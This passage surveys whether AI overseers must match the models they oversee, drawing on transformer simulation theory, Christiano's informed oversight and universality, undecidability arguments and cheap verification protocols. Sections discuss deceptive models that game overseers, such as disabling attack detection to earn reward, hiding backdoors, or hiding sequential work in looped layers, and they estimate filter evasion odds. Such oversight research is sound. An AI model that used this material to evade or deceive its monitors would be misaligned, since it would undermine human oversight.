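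Ordinary programs jump around in memory, so a tape machine can need *t*² steps to simulate *t* steps of a program. In *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, Li, Svete and colleagues (2026) avoid this slowdown by simulating the program's instructions directly. If the program handles words of *w* bits, where *w* is about log(*n* + *t*), each instruction takes O(*w*²) tokens, or O(*w*) if the program never multiplies or divides. Little improvement is possible, since writing down a word of *w* bits takes about *w* tokens. For a program that runs a million instructions on a short input, *w* is about 20. Ignoring constants, the direct simulation takes 20 million tokens without multiplication and 400 million with it, while simulating the program through a tape machine takes 10¹².

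A model can do more sequential work than the length of its written reasoning suggests. *Looped* transformers run the same block of layers several times before they write a token. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that performs *L* steps of a simulation in *L* such repetitions and writes one token instead of *L*. An overseer that judged the model's sequential work by its visible reasoning would underestimate it by a factor of *L*.

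### The context window as memory

The *context window* is the stretch of recent tokens that a pass can attend to. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction searches the whole history, so its window has to be as long as the run. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) shows that the window's length only has to match the simulated machine's memory, *s*. Their construction uses the window as a queue that holds the tape. Each pass reads the oldest token in the window and writes an updated copy at the other end. The tape may have to rotate almost fully to reach the right cell, so one step can take about *s* tokens, and a run of *t* steps can take O(*t* × *s*).

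Li and Wang prove that when *s* is at least the input length *n*, transformers with a window of O(*s*) tokens solve exactly the problems that Turing machines solve in O(*s*) memory. The number of weights and their precision stay fixed, however long the input is. By Williams's theorem, a window of about √(*t* log *t*) tokens could then reproduce a Turing machine's run of *t* steps, though the transformer would have to write exponentially many tokens.

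A factor of *s* per step is far too large in practice. In *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, Li and Wang (2025) reduce it to about *s*^(6*k*/*K*), where *k* is the number of tapes and *K* is the number of attention heads (units that each carry out attention separately) across all layers. They use many queues of increasing size and rarely access the larger ones, much as Hennie and Stearns did with zones of tape. With two tapes and 6,000 heads, the factor is about 2 for any memory up to 2⁵⁰⁰ cells.

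These constructions simplify attention so that each head either picks out a single position or averages evenly over several, in some cases over all the earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) analyses attention as real models compute it, with rounded numbers. The paper's transformer also saves memory by periodically writing a summary and continuing from the summary alone.

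| Construction | Tokens for *t* steps | Context window | What must grow with longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | O(*t*) | *n* + *t* | Numerical precision |
| Li and Wang, one queue | O(*t* × *s*) | O(*s*) | Only the encoding of positions |
| Li and Wang, many queues | O(*t* × *s*^*c*), for any fixed *c* > 0 | O(*s*) | Only the encoding of positions |
| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | O(*t*) | O(*s*) | Depth and width, in proportion to log *s* |

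### Transformers that simulate transformers

A small transformer could in principle run any larger one from a description in its prompt, since a Turing machine can do a transformer's arithmetic. But the description includes the larger model's weights, so to run a model with 70 billion weights, the overseer would need room in its context for 70 billion numbers.

Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, supply the simulated model's weights through the *embedding*, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. The rest of their universal transformer is fixed. It has as many layers and heads as the model it simulates but is much wider, meaning that its lists are longer. A width of O(*L* × *d*) is enough to simulate any model with *L* layers, one head per layer and head size *d*. With *H* heads per layer, where *H* is at least 2, the width is O(*H*^*L* × *d*), because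 information can pass through a different head in each layer and the construction reserves room for every path. For 12 layers of 8 heads there are about 69 billion paths. Any method that reproduces the simulated model's attention patterns needs a width of at least *H*^(*L*/2), here about 262,000, but a method that works in some other way might need less. The theorem covers a simplified transformer and extends to some more realistic parts, but not to standard layer normalisation, a rescaling step that most models use.

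Yu and Alman (2025) prove in *Two Heads Are Better than One* that a transformer with input length *M* can simulate one with input length *N* in O((*N*/*M*)²) calls, given the larger one's weights. If a strong model reads 200,000 tokens and its overseer reads only 2,000, the overseer needs about 10,000 calls. If each position in the strong model attends only to nearby positions, about 100 calls are enough. The method lets an overseer make up for a short context but doesn't save computing power, because the calls together do about as much arithmetic as the strong model's original pass.

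In *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*, Dutta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) build a transformer that takes an attention layer's weights and input and computes the layer's output. To multiply two matrices, it needs three layers and a number of heads proportional to the number of entries in the product. The attention scores between 1,000 tokens form a matrix with a million entries, so simulating even one layer this way takes a very large number of heads.

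### Weights that training may not find

These theorems show that some weights would carry out the simulation, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues tested this by training only the embedding and output table of their universal transformer. One task was to find the last earlier occurrence of a letter, take the letter after it, and repeat this three times. The attention-only version scored 39%, compared with 20% for guessing and 99.5% for a fully trained transformer. A version with layer normalisation and connections that carry each layer's input forward scored 100%, though the theorem does not cover it. The researchers attribute the attention-only version's low score to training rather than a lack of capacity.

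Models can also fail at tasks for which simple methods exist. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, asked five DeepSeek models from early 2025 to add up lists of *n* small whole numbers, without fixing the length of their written reasoning. Success fell roughly as e^(−*n*/ν), with ν about 26 for the model with 1.5 billion weights and 364 for the one with 70 billion. If we ignore the small corrections in the fit, the smaller model has about a 2% chance of adding 100 numbers correctly, and the larger one about a 76% chance. A fixed-size transformer with suitable weights could add lists of any length.

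Training does sometimes succeed. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. A 12-layer model that wrote summaries was trained only on runs of up to 4,096 tokens, yet it solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took one million to nine million tokens. The model made up for its small size by running for longer, while its memory requirement stayed constant. But the researchers supplied the procedure and examples of its runs, and an overseer would rarely have such a description of what a stronger model does.

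### Running the strong model's own weights

If the developer gives the overseer the strong model's weights, the overseer can run them on ordinary hardware and reproduce the strong model exactly, with no special construction, but this takes as much computation as the strong model itself. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) uses the common estimate of 2*N* operations per token for a model with *N* weights. For 70 billion weights and 24,000 tokens of output, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, ten times what a model with 7 billion weights would need to read the same text. The estimate is too low for long reasoning because it leaves out attention, which according to *Kinetics* (2025) can take 10 to 1,000 times as much computation as the rest. The overseer must also store all the weights, about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Predicting something useful from the weights without running them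 might take less computation.

### What more time cannot supply

Some of the information a model needs to answer a question is already in its weights before the question is asked. Complexity theorists call such information an *advice string*, an extra input that a machine receives without having to compute it and that is the same for all questions of a given length. Advice can save time, and it can also make an uncomputable problem solvable. Suppose the question is a row of *n* ones, and the answer is whether the *n*th program on some list ever halts. No machine can compute this for every *n* without advice, but a machine with one bit of advice for each *n* can read out the answer.

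If a fact is missing from an overseer model's weights, longer reasoning cannot supply it unless the fact follows from something else the overseer knows. The weights can also store only a limited amount of information, since 1.5 billion weights of 16 bits each hold at most 24 billion bits.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. For most of them, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy, and GPT-5 mini made up more answers when it reasoned longer.

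A small model can reason about as well as a larger one but know fewer facts, as two models from Thinking Machines show. Inkling Small has less than a third as many weights as the company's larger model, Inkling. According to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*, Inkling Small scores 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Inkling scores 87%. But on a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026), Inkling Small gets 31% right and Inkling 40%, even though both write about the same number of tokens per task across the firm's main tests. The comparison is imperfect because the two models may also differ in training. If the overseer gets the missing facts from the untrusted model, it has to check them.

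### How far more reasoning closes the gap

When a small model has the knowledge a task requires, it can often close part of the gap with a larger model by reasoning for longer. According to *Exstill* (2026), Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that a small model could outperform one 14 times its size on problems the small model could already partly solve. *Exstill* also cites a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights that scores 55.9% on graduate-level science questions with reasoning and 41.7% without.

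The computation a weaker model needs to match a stronger one varies widely. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models trained with a tenth as much computation as others needed about 14 times as many tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond (1.6 million instead of 111,300). In some cases, the weaker model remains less accurate with any amount of computation developers have tried. *OckBench* (2025) reports that Qwen3.5-9B averaged 116,200 tokens per problem and got 21.5% right. A much larger model from the same family, which uses 17 billion of its 397 billion weights for each token, got 67.5% right with 26,200 tokens. By the 2*N* estimate, the small model did about 2.3 times as much computation for less than a third of the accuracy.

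Researchers disagree about whether a larger model or longer reasoning is the better use of a fixed amount of compute. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models with 1 to 8 billion weights often match ones with over 30 billion by reasoning longer, while using less compute in total. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) finds that on most tasks a larger model without long reasoning beats a smaller one with it at equal compute, because the reasoning makes outputs 7 to 15 times longer. The gap narrows on open-ended questions. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the resources a model uses. *Kinetics* counts attention and memory access for models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, and concludes that earlier work considerably overestimated small models.

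*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that a developer who plans to have a model answer each question many times can make the best use of a given total budget by training a smaller model for longer than the usual rule recommends. In this result, a question counts as solved if any attempt is right, so an overseer would still have to recognise the right one.

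## The view that an overseer must match what it oversees

Several arguments suggest that an overseer needs roughly as many resources as the model it oversees, or even slightly more. The oldest is about prediction and comes from science fiction.

### Predicting a better player

The novelist Vernor Vinge wanted to write about the first person with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried a similar story, the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author cannot work out what ideas a much cleverer character would have.

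Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Vingean uncertainty* turns this into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue, including the people who built it, cannot predict all its moves. Yampolskiy (2019) presents a formal version, an impossibility result about precisely and consistently predicting which actions a smarter-than-human system will take.

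An overseer that could predict the program's every move would be as strong as the program, however it made its predictions. This includes an overseer that ran a copy of the program on equal hardware. Likewise, an overseer that could predict every clause of the supply contract could have drafted it.

Very simple, closed domains are an exception. Someone who knows the best play in noughts and crosses will never face a player too strong to predict. In richer domains, a system can be unpredictable without being stronger overall. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that searches a part of the problem that people handle badly. Its strategies may surprise them even if it is less competent than they are, so an overseer that matches a model's average ability may still fail to predict it.

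### Knowing what the agent knows

An overseer that gives rewards seems to have an easier job, since it can read the output before scoring it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the scoring can still go wrong if the model knows something about its output that the overseer doesn't, a problem he called *informed oversight*.

Suppose the overseer is training a model to produce original paintings. A copy of an obscure painting may look as good as an original, and if copying is easier, the model will learn to copy. The overseer can catch this if the model keeps its sources in an external memory that the overseer can inspect. This is much harder if the model absorbed the sources into its weights during training.

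Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem more formally. Agent *A* produces an output *y*, and overseer *B* gives it a reward *B*(*y*), which is meant to estimate the output's true value *U*(*y*). If the estimate is *efficient* relative to *A*, which roughly means that *A* cannot predict whether it will be too high or too low, then *A* does best by producing outputs that really are good. If *A* can predict *B*'s errors, *A* does better by producing outputs that *B* overrates. This can happen even when *B* is the smarter of the two, just as a critic can miss plagiarism by a less clever writer because the critic has not read the book that was copied.

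In the contract example, the drafting model may have learned from thousands of court rulings that judges refuse to enforce the wording of clause 212. An overseer without that knowledge finds the clause clear and gives it the top score. The problem is worse in Christiano's security example, because the model has a reason to hide things. It receives a reward whenever its overseer concludes that nobody has attacked the network, so it can earn the reward either by preventing attacks or by disabling whatever would have revealed them. Even an overseer that sees every bit the model sends may not know what those bits do.

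When a reader suggested that the overseer give low marks to anything it doesn't understand, Christiano raised two objections. First, some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a model that had to avoid them would lose out to less restricted models. Second, no clean line separates the actions an overseer understands from those it doesn't, because every action has some consequences that nobody foresees. Asking the model to explain itself only partly helps, because the overseer also needs to know why an output might be bad, and the model that produced it has little incentive to point this out.

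Christiano's preferred solution is to make the overseer stronger than the model, for example by giving a person the help of many AI assistants. An overseer that costs ten times as much to run as the model is still affordable if it scores well under a tenth of the model's outputs.

### Universality

It is hard to say exactly when an overseer knows everything relevant that a model knows. Christiano's later post *Towards formalizing universality* attempts a definition by comparing a question-answering system *A*, such as a person with AI assistants, to an arbitrary computation *C*.

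1. To find out what *A* believes, ask it.
2. *C* may not answer questions, so its beliefs have to come from some reasonable interpretation of its behaviour. If a program outputs 1 on the number 113327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one can say that it knows 113327 is prime. One can also assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves how much it thinks a pawn is worth. An interpretation counts as reasonable if it doesn't do the hard work itself.
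3. *A* *dominates* *C* if an observer who learns what both believe would always go with *A*.
4. *A* is *universal* if, when adapted to any computation *C*, it dominates every set of beliefs that a reasonable interpretation could ascribe to *C*.

Step 3 has a formula. Let *E* be the observer's expectation, *E*ᴬ the expectation of *A*, *X* any bounded quantity, and Φ any simple fact about what *A* and *C* believe. Then *A* dominates *C* if

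*E*[*X* | Φ] = *E*[*E*ᴬ[*X*] | Φ].

For example, let *X* be 1 if a court would uphold clause 212 and 0 if it would not. The overseer puts the probability that *X* = 1 at 0.9, and the drafting model's estimate, on the best reading of its internal computation, is 0.3. If the overseer dominates the model, an observer who knows both figures should also put the probability at 0.9. An observer who would settle on 0.6 thinks the model's estimate reflects something the overseer has missed.

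No system could be more accurate about everything, because even learning a true fact will move some of one's other estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore requires less of *A*, but his weaker definition depends on the observer. An overseer has to know everything the observer knows, so a debate that Alice judges can be universal for Christiano only if he thinks that Alice knows everything he does.

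If the overseer is universal, informed oversight follows fairly directly. Suppose the reward for an action is the overseer's estimate of its value. If the model prefers one action to another because its reward is higher, the overseer expects that action to be better. An observer who knew everything the model believed would agree with the overseer, and so would have no reason to expect a worse result. Christiano gives the example of a model that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a universal overseer knows about it. The model could still succeed through a lucky guess that the overseer had good reason to consider silly.

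No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with *C* and hopes that it needs to be only slightly more powerful than *C*, comparing this to the modest slowdown of a universal Turing machine. In the discussion below the post, Christiano says the target is an overseer with budget *kn* that dominates a computation with budget *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. On this account, an overseer only as powerful as the computation is not quite enough.

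Nobody has shown that such an overseer exists. In the post, Christiano is more confident about some kinds of computation than others. If a program deduces good predictions from a few axioms, an overseer with the same data can see that the axioms fit and then follow the deductions. The task is harder if the program simulates a room atom by atom and the overseer has to work out from the atoms what two people there are thinking. He worries most about opaque methods that work well in practice without any argument a person could follow for why they work.

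A commenter objects that behaviour alone does not determine beliefs, so the interpretation would have to supply them. Christiano's definition avoids choosing one interpretation by requiring the overseer to compete with all the reasonable ones, but it doesn't specify exactly which interpretations are reasonable. The definition also has a gap if training found a harmful strategy and stored only the result in the weights, because the finished model may then have no belief about the strategy that anyone could ascribe to it. The overseer would need to dominate the whole training process as well as the model.

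### The argument from complexity

Complexity theory offers a version of the view that does not need to define knowledge. The time hierarchy theorem implies that an overseer with much less computing time than a model cannot reproduce every computation the model could carry out. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters that use much less compute than the model they guard cannot catch all harmful content.

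Ball and colleagues also see problems with making the filter as strong as the model. A developer would first have to align such a filter, and could then use it in place of the untrusted model. This is a serious problem for a filter, which has to read every prompt, but less so for an overseer like Christiano's, which can score a small sample of outputs during training.

These are worst-case results. The hierarchy theorem gives no reason to think that drafting a supply contract is a computation the overseer can't perform. The filtering theorem shows only that for some models every low-compute filter fails, and Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may be contrived.

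They also point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses in computer security that seemed contrived. In 2016, someone stole over $60 million through a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed to be only of theoretical interest. A user who wants help with a weapon will look for whatever the filter misses, and a deceptive model might look for whatever its overseer misses.

### Undecidability and the programs people choose

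A broader argument starts from Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will halt. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every non-trivial *semantic* property, which is one that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. Safety seems to be such a property. For any program *Q*, we can build another that runs *Q* in isolation and then deletes the client's files if *Q* halts. The new program is harmful exactly when *Q* halts, so a checker that could correctly tell whether any program is harmful would also solve the halting problem.

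*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a reduction of this kind to argue that no verifier can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a similar limit for a well-behaved AI system that judges whether other programs will enter a harmful state. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) describes in the language of logic why one harmful action shows that a program is unsafe, while no finite number of harmless actions shows that it is safe.

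In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) concludes that any supervisor good enough to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI, so it would need its own supervisor, and the chain would never end.

However, these arguments do not support parity, because they apply to overseers of every strength, including those far stronger than the model. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a machine with an oracle for the halting problem, which no real computer could have. Even that machine cannot decide whether machines with the same oracle halt. If undecidability ruled out oversight by a weaker overseer, it would also rule out oversight by one as strong as the model.

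The theorems don't rule out oversight, because they concern a checker that has to classify every possible program correctly. Consider a program that is supposed to add two positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. It first runs some Turing machine *T* for up to *a* steps. If *T* halts within those steps, the program returns *a* + *b* − 1, and otherwise it returns *a* + *b*. The program adds correctly on all inputs only if *T* never halts, so no general method can tell which programs of this form add correctly. Engineers can still build calculators that add, because they can choose a program whose correctness they can establish and don't have to classify all the others.

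A checker can also reject any program that it cannot show to have the required property. According to *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026), compilers deal with Rice's theorem through type systems and other conservative analyses. Such analyses reject some harmless programs in order never to accept a harmful one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to apply the same policy to powerful AI, with hardware that runs only programs that carry a proof of safety, since such proofs are hard to find but easy to check.

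Developers did not choose today's language models for being easy to check, though. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect that powerful programs with proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. Verification also requires someone to define "safe" precisely, which is easier for computer access than for a fair contract. The reply to the undecidability argument therefore shows that some programs can be verified, but it doesn't give an overseer a method for verifying the model it has.

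Strictly speaking, undecidability does not apply to a language model with fixed limits on its input and output, since it always halts and one could in principle test every prompt. Testing them all is impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can in principle verify a single fixed system, although this may be intractable in the worst case. The stronger claim is that, for systems that modify themselves, no algorithm can always determine from today's certificate whether the next version will be safe.

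But an overseer could demand a new certificate for each change and refuse any change that lacks one. Gumbau Mezquita regards such measures as a sacrifice of generality, and they are, because the overseer would reject some safe improvements. The disagreement is about whether that sacrifice is worth making, and theorems of computability can't settle it.

### Moves and results

*Vingean uncertainty* itself contains the main reply to the argument from prediction. Deep Blue's programmers could not tell where it would move next, but they knew it was trying to win. A player facing a much stronger program becomes more certain of losing, even though its next move is harder to predict.

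The article shows how odd this is with a hypothetical second player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities an observer assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. In any given position, the observer has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move is probably a good one if Deep Blue makes it and a blunder if RandomBlue does. The observer's beliefs about the result do not follow from the beliefs about single moves, because the observer lacks the computing power to trace where all the possible moves lead.

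So an overseer might vouch for a stronger model without predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that designs its own successor would likewise have to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, it would rely on general statements, such as that the successor will only take actions it expects to serve a certain goal.

We can predict that Deep Blue will win without predicting its moves because its programmers wrote the goal into the program and anyone can see who has won. With an untrusted model that drafts contracts, nobody wrote the goal into the program, and not everyone can tell whether a contract is good. The model's skill is a reason to expect a good contract if it is trying to serve the client, but a bad contract that looks good if it is trying to get past the overseer. Predicting the result takes less computation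 than predicting the moves, but it requires knowing the model's goal, which is often what the overseer wants to find out.

### The claims that remain

An overseer does have to match a stronger model to predict all of its outputs. Yudkowsky's argument for this is stronger than the one from the hierarchy theorem, because it isn't limited to worst cases. If the model does better than the overseer on ordinary contracts, the overseer must mispredict some of what the model writes in them. The overseer can still predict much of the text, just as a weak chess player can foresee an obvious recapture.

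A filter that runs outside the model and uses little compute also cannot be relied on to cover all inputs, provided the cryptographic assumptions hold and the filter must let ordinary prompts through. Partial coverage may still be useful, depending on who is sending the prompts. If a filter misses 1% of harmful prompts and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 300 has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer closes the account after the first 20 refusals, that chance falls to about 18%.

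Informed oversight is a weaker requirement than either of these. The overseer needs to know the facts that bear on how good an output is, which Christiano distinguishes from understanding everything the model does. For example, fitting a line to data by computer is much easier than working out a good line by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no information that its user lacks. The overseer needs these facts most when training pushes the model hard towards whatever the overseer overrates. If the overseer's mistakes were random and nobody exploited them, its scores would be noisy but still useful. An overseer with less time and memory than the model could in principle meet the requirement if it had a reliable way to get the missing facts from the model.

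## The view that checking an answer is cheaper than finding it

An overseer that cannot reproduce a stronger model's work may still be able to check the result. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) uses the familiar example of someone who multiplies two 1000-digit primes and publishes only the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but anyone who receives them can confirm the answer in a split second. An overseer can check a model's answer this way without knowing how the model found it or whether the model is honest, because wrong numbers give the wrong product. For tasks like this, the overseer doesn't need to simulate the model, and the model can be far more capable than the overseer.

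Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so someone could still find a fast method and close this gap. Matrix multiplication has a smaller gap between finding and checking, but theorists have proved that it exists.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose an untrusted model multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* and reports the product *C*. The schoolbook method takes *n* multiplications for each of the *n*² entries, or *n*³ in total. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with much less computation.

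1. After the model has committed to *C*, flip a coin for each of the *n* entries of a vector *r*, and set the entry to 0 or 1.
2. Compute *Br*, then *A*(*Br*), then *Cr*. Each takes about *n*² multiplications, so a trial takes about 3*n*².
3. Reject *C* if *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* differ.

A correct product always passes. If *C* is wrong, *C* − *AB* has a non-zero entry in some column *j*. With all the other coin flips held fixed, switching *r*ⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the entry of (*C* − *AB*)*r* in the same row by a non-zero amount, so that entry is zero for at most one of the two values. Each trial therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2, and 20 trials with fresh vectors all miss it with probability at most about one in a million.

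For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model reports 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (1, 0), *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19, 43), so the overseer misses the error. With *r* = (0, 1), *A*(*Br*) is (22, 50) but *Cr* is (22, 51), so the overseer rejects the answer.

How much this saves depends on the fastest way to multiply matrices. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces the history. Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969, and others had reduced it to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026 and proved in November that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have made multiplying almost as fast as checking.

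Ignoring constants, the proved gap is a factor of only *n*^(1/4), which is 10 for matrices with 10,000 rows. Twenty trials take 60*n*² multiplications, which is less than *n*^(9/4) only when *n* is above 60⁴, or about 13 million. The overseer can reduce the work by choosing each entry of *r* from a million possible values. At most one of the million values of *r*ⱼ can hide an error, so a single trial is as reliable as 20 trials with coin flips, and it takes fewer than *n*^(9/4) multiplications once *n* exceeds 81.

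| Rows | Schoolbook method | *n*^(9/4) | 20 trials with coin flips | One trial with a million values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10¹² | 10⁹ | 6 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 10⁸ | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁶ |

In practice the gap is much wider, because nobody can use the fastest methods. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm with an exponent as close to 9/4 as one likes, but Pass calls it "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method already takes about 170 times as much computation as 20 trials of the check.

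### Certificates

Checking a matrix product requires no supporting evidence, but for many other problems the model has to supply evidence with its answer. For problems in NP, this evidence is a witness, such as a combination of facts under which the contract both requires and forbids the same delivery.

*Knowing the Answer Is Not Solving the Problem* (Maier, 2026) describes a small experiment on formulas with 40 yes-or-no variables. Finding an assignment that satisfied the whole formula took 23,733 checks of single conditions, while confirming a stored assignment took 170. With known methods, this difference grows quickly as the formulas get larger. But a stored verdict of "unsatisfiable", like the claim that a contract contains no contradiction, came with no short piece of evidence to check, so confirming it meant redoing the proof.

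### Asking the prover questions

A prover can get round this if the overseer can ask questions. The prover counts the contradictions and proves that the count is zero.

The first step is to turn the contract's conditions into a polynomial. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" becomes *xy*, "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" becomes *x* + *y* − *xy*. The resulting polynomial *g* equals 1 for every combination of facts that produces a contradiction and 0 for every other, so its sum over all 2ⁿ combinations is the number that produce a contradiction. The *sum-check* protocol lets a verifier test a claim about this total without doing the addition.

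In a small example, *g* is *x* + *y* − *xy*, where *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. It equals 1 for three of the four combinations, so the true total is 3, but a dishonest prover claims that it is 4. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks for the total over *y* alone, as a polynomial in *x*. The true answer is *x* + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. A prover that claims 4 has to send something else, such as 2*x* + 1, whose values add up to 4.
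2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 50. The prover's polynomial gives 101, which counts as 0, whereas the true value is 51. The prover is now committed to a false claim with one variable fewer, namely that *g*(50, 0) + *g*(50, 1) = 0.
3. The prover sends a polynomial in *y* to support this claim. The verifier picks a random *y*, computes *g*(50, *y*) itself and compares the two.

Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so in each round the verifier misses the lie for at most one of the 101 values it might pick. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree on at most *d* values, so the same argument works for more complicated formulas.

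For a contract with 300 facts, the verifier would work modulo a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, so that a non-zero count could not reduce to zero. If each fact appears at most ten times in the formula, the verifier receives 300 polynomials with at most 11 coefficients each and evaluates *g* once. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability below 10⁻⁸⁶.

IP is the class of problems that a polynomial-time verifier can decide in a polynomial number of such rounds. Adi Shamir extended the sum-check idea to prove that IP = PSPACE. An overseer with polynomial time can therefore check who wins when the client and the supplier take turns settling the facts. Programmers have begun to use interactive proofs. *iSMC* (2026) presents a tool that determines whether a system has a required property and gives an interactive proof of its answer.

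However, the honest prover in the general theorem may need exponential time. For the contract with 300 facts, the obvious way to compute the prover's messages is to add about 2³⁰⁰ terms, which no AI model can do. The theorem therefore shows how little computation the verifier needs, but it assumes a prover that may never exist.

### Provers that could exist

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a doubly efficient protocol for computations that a real machine can carry out. They write the computation as a circuit and start from a claim about its output. Each use of sum-check turns a claim about one layer's values into a claim about the layer before it, until the claim concerns only the input, which the verifier can read.

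For a circuit with *n* inputs, *S* gates, *D* layers and sufficiently regular wiring, the verifier takes about *n* + *D* steps, multiplied by some power of log *S*. The prover originally took time polynomial in *S*. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the prover in later versions takes at most about log *S* times as long as the computation itself, and sometimes only a constant factor longer. For a computation with a million inputs and 10¹² gates in 1,000 layers, the verifier takes about a million steps to read the input and 40,000 to follow the layers, ignoring constants and counting a single factor of log *S* for the layers.

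The protocol suits a single pass of a neural network because the circuit is shallow. An overseer could use it to confirm that an output came from certain weights and a certain prompt, without repeating the computation. The overseer would still have to read the weights, and would have to judge the output separately, as it would with an exact copy of the model.

The protocol saves little work on a long sequential program, because such a program has about as many layers as steps. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum later gave a protocol for programs that take polynomial time but little memory.

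Other methods work for any program. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes a protocol with two provers that cannot communicate with each other, so the verifier can test their answers for consistency. To check a run of *T* steps, the verifier needs slightly more time than it takes to read the input, plus a power of log *T*. It follows that one can rewrite any proof in a longer form that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places.

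A *succinct argument* uses this rewritten proof with a single prover. The prover writes out the long proof but sends only a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a cryptographic function computes from it. The verifier then asks what is at random places in the proof, and the prover answers, with evidence that what it reveals matches the hash. In the Fiat–Shamir variant, the prover generates the verifier's questions by hashing its own messages, so the two need not interact. In both versions, a prover that could find two proofs with the same hash could change its answers after seeing the questions.

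| Method | Prover's work | Verifier's work | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | Multiplying the matrices | 3*n*² per trial | Any prover |
| NP certificate | No polynomial method known for the hardest problems | Polynomial in *n* | Any prover |
| IP = PSPACE | Up to exponential in *n* | Polynomial in *n* | Any prover |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, improved | *S*, times at most about log *S* | *n* + *D*, times a power of log *S* | Any prover |
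| Succinct argument | *T*, times a power of log *T* | About *n*, plus a power of log *T* | Provers that cannot break the cryptography |

### Models trained to prove their answers

A language model is not automatically able to follow such a protocol. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies how to train one to do so. A person first writes a verifier for a task with definite right answers and proves that it accepts any wrong answer with probability at most *s*. The model gives an answer and then responds to the verifier's queries. The model is β-*self-proving* if the verifier accepts with probability at least β on inputs from a given distribution.

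Such a model is right at least a fraction β − *s* of the time, but the guarantee about single answers is more useful. Suppose a model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks and answers a student's question with 42. The student can't tell from the score whether this answer is one of the wrong ones. The verifier would reject a wrong answer with high probability, even if the prover had unlimited computing power and had read the verifier's code. It may also reject some right answers, because the model may fail to prove them.

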